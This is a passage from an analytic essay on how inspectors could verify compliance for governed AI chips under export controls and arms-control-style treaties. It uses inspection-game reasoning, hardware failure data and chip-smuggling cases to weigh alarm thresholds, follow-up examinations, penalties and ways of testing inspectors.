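A machine can use secret keys in its processors to sign a record of the software and data it has loaded, and an auditor can check that record. In the more ambitious design that Petrie and Aarne favor, a small computer beside the AI chip checks whether the owner has kept to a rule and signs a certificate of the result, without revealing anything else about the work. A third option is to store short digital fingerprints of the chip's memory at random moments. The owner would later have to produce the memory contents that match the fingerprints, along with the code and data that explain how each set of contents led to the next.

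Here the alarm is a missing report, an invalid signature or a mismatch. A crash might explain a missing report, and faulty arithmetic might explain a mismatch. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes 37 interruptions at Meta caused by corrupted or invalid numbers. All came from seven servers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days.

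Even healthy chips may give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. To get identical results, Meta's engineers had to turn off some of the optimizations they normally use in training. An auditor who reruns part of a company's work would need to either impose the same restriction or allow small differences and decide how large a difference counts as suspicious. Petrie and Aarne give no error rate for any of these checks, and nobody seems to have published one.

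### Inspections and recalls

Inspectors can visit a data center and compare the serial numbers on the chips with those the owner reported. Avellar and Grunewald also propose random recalls, in which BIS picks a chip and gives its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

Couriers can be late, and records can be out of date. BIS's export records show how many chips a buyer has received in total, not how many are in the building today. Owners also replace broken chips, at about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, if nobody updated the list of serial numbers for a year, an inspector who looked for 100 of them at random would have a 36% chance of finding at least one missing.

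Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective but give no error rates. Inspections can miss violations. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived inspectors about servers that had already gone to China.

### How often chips fail innocently

A failed chip can miss a scheduled message, return a wrong result or force somebody to open the machine. Hardware failure rates therefore indicate how many innocent events an inspector might have to explain, although a failure is not itself a tamper alarm.

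In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 78% of them due to hardware. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, or about one failure per GPU every four and a half years. In two of the 17 failures, a server became unreachable over the network.

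*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of a university system with 1,168 GPUs. The GPU servers were unavailable 0.5% of the time, so a location check at a random moment would find about one in 200 servers unable to respond. One server took 23 hours to recover, and a chip in it could have missed nearly a day of check-ins.

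Network faults add to these numbers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches and 0.051% of those switches fail each month. A switch failure can silence many chips at once. An inspector who treated each silence as separate evidence would wrongly conclude that something serious had happened.

Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. According to *Leto* (2026), one study found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often on H100 GPUs as on older A100s, possibly because the H100s had more memory.

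Many faults also leave nothing for an inspector to examine. *Leto* cites two studies in which restarting the job on the same hardware fixed 23% of failures at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and 73% on a 256-GPU system. An honest owner might have only a log entry to show that a chip went silent because of a passing fault.

Company engineers can usually find out what went wrong. Only 7 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified had no known cause. When they deliberately introduced about 1,500 faults, their diagnostic tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system at ByteDance that predicts one type of memory failure, and 80% of its warnings proved correct within two days. These results all rely on detailed data that the owner collects, and a treaty inspector might have no reason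 to trust data from the party under inspection.

Faults also tend to recur on the same machines. At Lablup's site, operators sometimes excluded broken, slow or suspect servers from training jobs, and 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. Repeated alarms from one server may therefore indicate a defect rather than a persistent violator.

### What the payoffs would be

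The table lists what each of the treaty game's six payoffs would consist of when an export agency checks a chip reseller or buyer, and when a treaty body checks a state.

| Payoff | Export agency and reseller or buyer | Treaty body and state |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's loss from a false alarm (e) | Staff time, lost sales, friction with an ally | A needless crisis, less trust in the treaty |
| Inspector's loss from a detected violation (a) | Chips already diverted, but the agency can stop further sales | A broken treaty, but time to respond |
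| Inspector's loss from an undetected violation (c) | A restricted user trains AI on the chips, and smuggling continues | One state gains a secret lead |
| Inspectee's loss from a false alarm (f) | Downtime, an investigation, perhaps a disabled chip | Interrupted work, exposed secrets, public suspicion |
| Inspectee's loss from a detected violation (b) | Fines, prison, loss of supply | Sanctions, loss of chips, rivals abandoning their own limits |
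| Inspectee's gain from an undetected violation (d) | Profit on the resale | Economic or military advantage |

### An export agency and a reseller

The gain d is the easiest to estimate because smuggled chips have a price. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* mentions one case in which prosecutors charged three people in connection with $2.5 billion worth of chips. Both figures are the value of the chips, and the smugglers' profit is presumably much smaller.

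The law gives some idea of b. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and allowed prison sentences of up to 20 years. A location check raises the alarm only after the chips have moved, by which time the buyer has probably paid. A reseller who keeps the profit and pays a fine is in the position Png analyzed.

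Suppose the profit is 30% of a shipment's value (an invented figure) and the fine is twice the shipment's value. Deterrence then requires the chance of fining a guilty reseller to be at least 15 percentage points higher than the chance of fining an innocent one. A mediocre test could achieve that. But if the agency could collect only a tenth of the fine from a company abroad, the fine would be smaller than the profit, so even certain detection would not deter the reseller. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can fine foreign companies on its own authority, but arrests require the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and extradition. For a reseller beyond the reach of American courts, b may be mainly the loss of future supplies.

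A compliant buyer's loss, f, depends on what happens after an alarm. If the agency only asks for another reading, f is close to zero. If the chip stops working during a large training job, it can hold up all the other chips in the job. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a conventional job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes, which wastes almost 17,000 GPU-hours. Their improved method reduces the stall to 3 minutes.

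There is less evidence about the agency's own losses. The administration requested $450 million for BIS in 2027, but that covers all of its work, so the figure is little help in estimating the cost of one false alarm. Some industry groups fear that the bill would hurt American sales abroad, but other companies dispute this. Nobody has measured how many customers a false accusation would drive away.

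The values of the losses a and c are guesses. FDD Action cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, but how much that harms the United States is a matter of opinion. For the inspection game, the difference between the two losses matters more than either one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that diverted chips are hard to track or recover, so a location alarm may do little more than prevent the next shipment. In that case, a would be nearly as large as c. In the treaty game with a fixed test, halving the difference roughly doubles the violation rate.

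For a single chip, the assumption that a false alarm is less bad than a detected violation may also be wrong, because wrongly accusing a large customer could do much more harm than the diversion of one chip. The game makes more sense if a violation means diverting a whole shipment, but then all six payoffs have to refer to the shipment.

### A treaty body and a state

No state has yet broken a treaty on AI chips, so every payoff in this setting is a guess. The gain d depends on what a state could achieve with secret computing power before others caught up. The value of b depends on whether other states would respond with sanctions or by racing ahead themselves. Rival governments might disagree about each by a factor of ten or more.

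The years of suspicion over missing plutonium at Tokai give a rough idea of f and e. An AI treaty could add another loss if investigators had to examine a company's or military's unpublished models. Certificates that reveal only whether the owner followed a rule make this unnecessary in normal operation, but they may not be enough to resolve an alarm.

Only the price of the hardware is easy to measure, and it matters most if an alarm permanently disables the chip. Innocent and guilty owners then lose the same chip, so if there is no further penalty, f equals b. The treaty game's condition for deterrence becomes

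b(1 − β − α) ≥ dβ

The radio sensor with its tuned panel has a false alarm rate of 2.4% and a miss rate of 20%. At those rates, disabling the chip would deter anyone who valued successful tampering at less than 3.9 times the chip's price. A company might well be below that limit, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage might not be.

The same sensor would be far too unreliable for the purpose. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per reading, a chip that took one independent reading a day would destroy itself after about six weeks on average. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be a significant burden in typical cases. If false alarms destroyed chips, a 1% chance of one over a chip's lifetime would add about 1% to the cost of the chips. With an enclosure around a rack of 72 chips, one false alarm could destroy them all.

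## Governed AI chips: choosing the alarm rate and responding to alarms

Most payoffs and error rates for governed chips are unknown, but an example with invented numbers can show how a regulator might choose an alarm threshold and how much the response to an alarm matters.

Suppose an inspector takes one reading from each of 100,000 chips in every inspection round. The readings follow the bell curves from the earlier examples, centered on 0 for intact chips and on 3 for tampered ones. False alarms do owners so little harm that f is negligible.

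### What weak penalties cost

As in the treaty game, deterrence then requires a detection probability of at least d/(b+d). An inspector who can commit to a threshold should set it to give α0, the lowest false alarm probability that achieves this detection probability.

| Penalty if detected (b) | Detection probability needed | False alarm probability (α0) | False alarms per 100,000 intact chips |
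|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 0.001% | 1 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 0.135% | 135 |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | 1.5% | about 1,500 |

The weaker the penalty, the more false alarms the inspector has to accept. From the top row to the bottom, the detection probability rises only eightfold, but false alarms rise more than 1,600-fold. The threshold has to fall from 4.28, which readings from intact chips almost never reach, to 2.16.

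A regulator unwilling to handle 1,500 false alarms a round might do better to raise the penalty than to buy better sensors. Raising the penalty from a quarter of the gain from diversion to the full gain would cut false alarms by more than 90%. The regulator could demand a deposit before the sale and keep it after a confirmed diversion, since a fine would do little to deter a reseller beyond the reach of American courts.

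The inspector can also use different thresholds for different owners. Avenhaus notes that in arms control, inspectors should put more effort into the groups for which violations are most profitable, and that violations will also be concentrated in those groups. Suppose the owners of 90,000 chips face a penalty of nine times their gain, and the owners of the other 10,000 face a penalty of a quarter of their gain. A single threshold that deters everyone produces about 1,500 false alarms, but separate thresholds produce only about 155. This works only if the inspector can tell the groups apart, and a buyer with a lot to gain has good reason to buy through a company that seems to have little to gain.

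### The same test at two tampering rates

Suppose the penalty equals the gain for everyone, so the threshold is 3 and the test catches half of all tampering. If owners have tampered with one chip in 1,000, the inspector should expect 50 true alarms and 135 false ones, so 27% of alarms are true. If they have tampered with one chip in 100,000, the inspector should still expect 135 false alarms, because the test has not changed, but there is only an even chance of a true one. About 0.4% of alarms are then true.

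The drop from 27% to 0.4% may mean that the threshold is deterring owners, but an official deciding whether to send a team abroad to investigate one alarm will see only a 1 in 270 chance of finding anything.

### Examining a chip before punishing its owner

A follow-up examination can improve those odds. Suppose it confirms 95% of true alarms and 0.1% of false ones. With one tampered chip in 100,000, it would confirm about 48 true alarms and 13 or 14 false ones over a hundred rounds, so about 78% of confirmed alarms would be true.

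The examination also wrongly clears 5% of the tampered chips that set off an alarm. This reduces overall detection from 50% to 47.5%, which no longer deters an owner whose gain equals the penalty. To restore deterrence, the sensor has to flag 52.6% of tampered chips, since 95% of 52.6% is 50%. This means lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.93, which raises α to about 0.17% and adds about 32 false alarms a round. An inspector who plans to examine flagged chips should therefore use a more sensitive alarm than one who plans to punish immediately.

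Two recent proposals for export controls follow this two-stage pattern. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal delays as the first check, then sending inspectors or asking for a video inspection when something looks wrong. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommend a similar combination in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). A central system would check locations by timing replies, and inspectors would investigate the leads in person.

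The two stages need to rely on different evidence. If an honest repair breaks a seal and sets off the sensor, an examiner who only looks at the seal will probably confirm the false alarm. Suppose the examination confirmed 5% of false alarms instead of 0.1%. With one tampered chip in 100,000 and the original threshold, only about 7% of confirmed alarms would come from tampered chips.

An examination can also miss a violation that the owner has prepared to hide. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after shipping the real ones to China. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed two of them using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas, which later fooled a Commerce Department audit. Requiring a fresh message signed with a key stored in a real chip would have been a better test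 than reading the stickers, because non-working replicas could not have produced one. Video would not necessarily help, since an owner could use AI to fake the feed, as Avellar and Grunewald warn.

If the examination confirmed only 60% of true alarms, the sensor would have to flag 83% of tampered chips to keep overall detection at 50%. The inspector would then have to examine about 2,100 false alarms a round instead of 167. If the examination confirmed fewer than half of true alarms, no sensor threshold could deter an owner whose gain equals the penalty.

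### Three responses to an alarm

The inspector could punish the owner after the first alarm, punish only after a confirming examination, or ignore alarms because most are false. The effect of each policy depends on how owners react to it.

Suppose owners would tamper with 1,000 of the 100,000 chips if tampering went unpunished. Tampering is worth half the penalty for 600 of those chips and 95% of the penalty for 399. The owner of the last chip will tamper whatever the inspector does. The table shows what happens in the next round, once owners have learned how the inspector responds.

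| Response | Chance that tampering leads to punishment | Innocent owners punished per round | Tampered chips | Share of first alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish after the first alarm | 50% | 135 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Examine first, threshold of 3 | 47.5% | about 0.1 | 400 | 60% |
| Examine first, threshold of 2.93 | 50% | about 0.2 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Ignore alarms | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 79% |

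(The third column counts an owner once for each intact chip.)

If the inspector punishes after the first alarm, innocent owners suffer the same penalty as guilty ones, so f rises to equal b. That hardly weakens deterrence, because each chip has only a 0.135% risk of a false alarm per round. But a company with 10,000 chips would expect 13 or 14 wrongful punishments a round and would probably buy its chips elsewhere if it could.

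Chips that disable themselves or that a regulator can disable remotely would make this response possible. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that regulators might eventually lock or slow down chips in restricted locations. The current American proposals are milder. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that software for timing a chip's replies could not affect how the chip runs. According to CSIS, the Chip Security Act leaves measures such as slowing chips down for later study. The draft CSIS examined specified no penalty for an owner who faked the location signals.

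If an examination comes before any punishment, f falls to the cost of hosting the examiners plus a tiny risk of wrongful punishment. If hosting them costs 1% of the penalty, an innocent owner's expected loss is about one seventieth of the loss under immediate punishment. This is the best of the three responses, provided the inspector lowers the threshold to compensate for examinations that fail to confirm real tampering.

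If the inspector keeps the threshold at 3, tampering becomes worthwhile for any owner whose gain exceeds 90.5% of the penalty. That includes the owners of the 399 chips for which the gain is 95%, so they are no longer deterred. The number of tampered chips rises so sharply, from 1 to 400, because the example puts many owners just below the borderline. With more varied gains, the same loss of detection would do less harm. Even with 400 chips tampered with, the inspector's record would look excellent, with about 190 confirmed violations and hardly any innocent owners punished.

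If the inspector ignores alarms, it harms no innocent owner, and f falls to zero. But all 1,000 chips are then open to tampering, and if the inspector looked at the alarms again, it would find that 79% were true. It might then resume investigations, reduce tampering and again conclude that most alarms are false. The company that set its intrusion detector from the previous year's attack rate went through the same cycle.

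An inspector can be right to ignore weak alarms if owners would rarely tamper anyway. Suppose one chip in 100,000 is tampered with whatever the inspector does, and missing a violation instead of catching it is 19 times as bad for the inspector as a false alarm. The best threshold is then 4.36, which catches only 9% of tampering. If the tampering rate is equally low only because the inspector acts on alarms, the best threshold is about 3. The inspector therefore has to know why so few owners tamper before choosing a threshold.

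### A state that nobody can punish

With a penalty of only 1% of the gain, the inspector must catch 99% of tampering to deter it, and will flag a quarter of all intact chips. With no penalty, even certain detection would not deter tampering.

A powerful state that expected a decisive advantage from secret AI development might be close to that limit. Alarms could still warn other states in time to respond. If their response reduced the advantage, it would lower d and might restore some deterrence.

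Other states could instead make violations harder to carry out. *The Closing Window* (2026) observes that a high enough perceived chance of subversion can undermine mutual verification, even if nobody has subverted the chip monitoring. States that distrust the monitoring could demand to see everything that runs on the chips or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm this. Inspectors could probably recognize a chip without power much more easily than they could tell a permitted calculation from a forbidden one. But all parties would lose the economic benefits of the chips, so even states that do not intend to cheat might refuse to switch them off.

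### Tampering with many chips at once

One tampered chip would be little use to a company or state that wants to train a large AI model, so a serious violation would probably involve many. If the sensors on different chips miss tampering independently, at least one of them is much more likely to catch the violation. For example, if a test has a 50% chance of catching each tampered chip, ten tampered chips would all escape only about once in 1,000 rounds of testing.

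An alarm about a whole data center needs a different threshold, because more chips produce more false alarms. An honest company with 1,000 chips has a 74% chance of at least one false alarm per round. If the inspector acts only when six or more chips raise an alarm, the chance of acting against an honest company is 0.3%, and the inspector still has a 99% chance of detecting tampering with 20 chips.

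A company that knew this rule could tamper with five chips instead, with only a 15% chance of being detected per round. It could also spread the tampering across several sites. The inspector would therefore also need to follow up at least some single alarms and combine results from sites under the same owner.

Both false alarms and missed tampering may be correlated across chips. A switch failure or a faulty software update could set off alarms on hundreds of intact chips, and an engineer who learns to defeat the sensor on one chip may be able to defeat it on every chip of the same design.

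Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new method of tampering evades every sensor, and otherwise every sensor detects it. An owner who tampers with 20 chips then gains 20 times as much as from one, but runs the same risk of detection. If the penalty does not increase with the number of chips, deterrence requires a detection probability of 95%, and the false alarm probability rises from 0.135% to about 9%. A penalty proportional to the number of chips avoids this, because 50% detection is still enough. Fitting chips with different types of sensor would also help, since one method would be less likely to defeat them all.

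### Provoking false alarms

An owner could deliberately set off alarms without doing anything forbidden, for example by heating an enclosure, shaking a server or unplugging a network cable. Examiners would find each chip intact. The owner could then point to a long list of mistaken accusations, or tamper with a few chips while the examiners were busy elsewhere.

Suppose the inspector can carry out 200 examinations a round, which is enough for the usual 167 false alarms. If owners provoke another 1,000 alarms and the inspector picks at random which ones to examine, it can examine only 17% of all alarms. The chance of catching a tamperer falls from 50% to less than 9%, and tampering becomes worthwhile for anyone whose gain exceeds about a tenth of the penalty.

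This is a realistic worry for an agency with few inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald say a small budget and outdated technology already make it hard for BIS, the US export control agency, to carry out its checks. They suggest accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

The inspector's best defense is to know how many false alarms to expect. A company with 10,000 intact chips would average about 17 false alarms a round. If faults were independent, it would exceed 30 in only about one round in 1,000, so 1,000 alarms from one company would be suspicious. The inspector could charge the company for examinations above a limit, or require it to replace chips that repeatedly raise alarms.

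Such charges would sometimes fall on honest owners, because hardware faults tend to recur on the same machines. A higher limit would reduce this problem but allow more provocation. Publishing the expected number of false alarms in advance would also protect the inspectorate's reputation, since a treaty body that had predicted 167 false alarms could report that many without embarrassment.

A state that benefits from the agreement might hesitate to use this tactic, because discrediting the sensors could lead its rivals to demand more intrusive inspections or abandon their own limits. A state that already wanted to leave and blame the inspectors would not have this reason to hesitate.

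### Inspectors who stop investigating

When examination and a threshold of 2.93 have reduced tampering to one chip, the inspector carries out about 168 examinations a round and confirms one violation every two rounds. A finance ministry reading the accounts would see about 340 examinations for each violation found, but not the violations prevented. If the examinations stopped, owners would tamper with another 999 chips each round, so each examination prevents about six violations.

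The same problem affects comparisons between inspection methods. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. That result helps inspectors choose how to search for chips already diverted. But once a method deters diversion, it finds fewer diverted chips per dollar, so this measure would make a successful program look wasteful.

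Investigators can also stop for reasons unrelated to false alarms. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported allegations that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed smuggling investigations. According to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of cases "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, and frustrated investigators began sending cases to the FBI. An owner cares about the chance of punishment, which is the chance of an alarm multiplied by the chance that somebody acts on it. If the allegations are true, better location checks alone would therefore have done little to deter smugglers who knew that investigations had stalled.

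An inspectorate that expects some lapses can allow for them. With a false alarm probability of 1%, the sensor catches 75% of tampering, and 71% is detected overall after the follow-up examination. The inspectorate could then neglect three alarms in ten, chosen at random, and still deter an owner whose gain equals the penalty. But it would have to handle about 1,000 false alarms a round, and the extra work might cause more lapses.

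Another safeguard is to give the decision to somebody with less reason to ignore an alarm. Kirstein cites Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee, who showed in 1989 that a government that cannot bind itself directly can benefit from delegating audits to an independent authority. The CSET researchers similarly recommend that a certified third party run the servers that check locations, to avoid conflicts of interest. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on December 1 that Nvidia will instead require foreign "neocloud" providers, which specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its own location tool for BIS audits. Nvidia makes money selling chips to these companies, so it may be reluctant to treat an ambiguous reading as suspicious.

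A treaty could also let other states start an investigation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of a violation can request a surprise "challenge inspection". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same right for facilities suspected of exceeding limits on computing power. Rivals would have more reason than tired inspectors to insist on a follow-up, but they might also use the right to harass each other or search for secrets. Limiting the number of requests per year would reduce that risk.

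A rule could also require officials to give written reasons for closing an alarm, and not accept "hardly anyone tampers" as a reason. Kirstein recounts a similar dispute over appeals courts, in which Steven Shavell argued that judges should not infer anything from the fact that somebody had appealed, and that having to write opinions would keep them from doing so. Kirstein doubts that it would, because an experienced judge can find acceptable wording for a conclusion reached on other grounds. An inspector who wanted to close a case could probably do the same by citing a plausible hardware fault.

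### Few confirmed cases

Suppose an inspectorate confirms five violations in a round. Owners might have tampered with ten chips, of which it caught half, or with 500, of which it caught 1%. Deterrence is working in the first case and failing in the second, even though the number of confirmed violations is the same.

Chip smuggling shows how large the difference can be. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that indictments and journalists had revealed just over ten smuggling schemes, and that most smuggling may be hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips to China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Direct evidence accounts for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, which could be almost all of the smuggling or less than a fifth of it.

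Few smuggling schemes are known, but even the lower estimate is too high for this to mean that export controls have deterred most smugglers. The estimate does not show how much smuggling there would have been without controls. Feldgoise says location checks would raise smugglers' costs and could deter some of them, but that exactly how much they would deter is "unknowable".

Outside evidence can show that an inspectorate is wrong to feel secure. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through university purchases and companies in Southeast Asia. An inspectorate whose alarms had missed those routes would know that its detection probability was lower than it thought. But investigators choose cases where they can find records, so these cases may not be typical.

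Hidden trackers could also help estimate how often a location check detects smuggling. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had placed trackers in selected shipments of AI servers. If trackers showed that 20 shipments had reached China and a separate location check had flagged 12 of them, the check's detection probability would be about 60%, with a wide margin of error. The estimate would apply mainly to smugglers like those the authorities already suspected.

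### Testing the inspectors

A more systematic method is to create violations and see whether the inspectorate finds them, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A separate team could tamper with 100 chips without telling the inspectors which ones. If the inspectorate confirmed 50, its detection probability would be about 50%, give or take ten percentage points. If it confirmed only five, then finding few real violations would be weak evidence that owners were complying.

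These results also help interpret a round with no confirmed violations. With 50% detection, five tampered chips would have only a 3% chance of all going unnoticed, so there were probably fewer than five. With 5% detection, nearly 70 tampered chips would have the same chance of all going unnoticed.

The tests should cover the whole process, including the response to an alarm. A sensor may correctly flag a test chip, but the alarm could then sit in a queue for months. A test team could also rent a warehouse and fill it with replicas to see whether inspectors notice. The Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled inspectors this way on one visit. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that, according to prosecutors, an auditor from the company missed another inspection he should have attended, a failure that better sensors would not fix.

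Test violations could also reduce the temptation to dismiss alarms. With 100 test chips in the example, about a quarter of all alarms would be true, even if owners had tampered with only one other chip. An official who closed alarms without investigating them would miss some tests and have to explain why. For this to work, examiners must not be able to recognize a test, and nobody should publicly accuse an owner before checking the alarm against a sealed list of test chips.

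A treaty body would probably need the inspected state's permission to alter chips in that state's data centers. It could run the test on its own chips instead, but those might differ from the ones a determined state would tamper with. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one.

A regulator could know the detection probability accurately and still not know whether owners would have complied without inspections. To find out, it could introduce location checks at different times for randomly chosen groups of buyers, then use trackers or trade records to compare how many chips each group diverted. The CSET researchers recommend letting each company choose its own location-checking method for an initial period. That would reveal practical problems and could produce the first real-world false alarm rates, but it would be a poor test of deterrence, because companies that chose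 stricter checks might have been more honest to begin with.

A few powerful states bound by a treaty could not run such an experiment. Exempting one of them from inspection for a year might allow the violation the treaty was meant to prevent, and there would be too few states for a meaningful comparison. Inspectors could measure how well they detect tampering, but they would have to judge from each state's likely gains and penalties whether it would comply without inspections.
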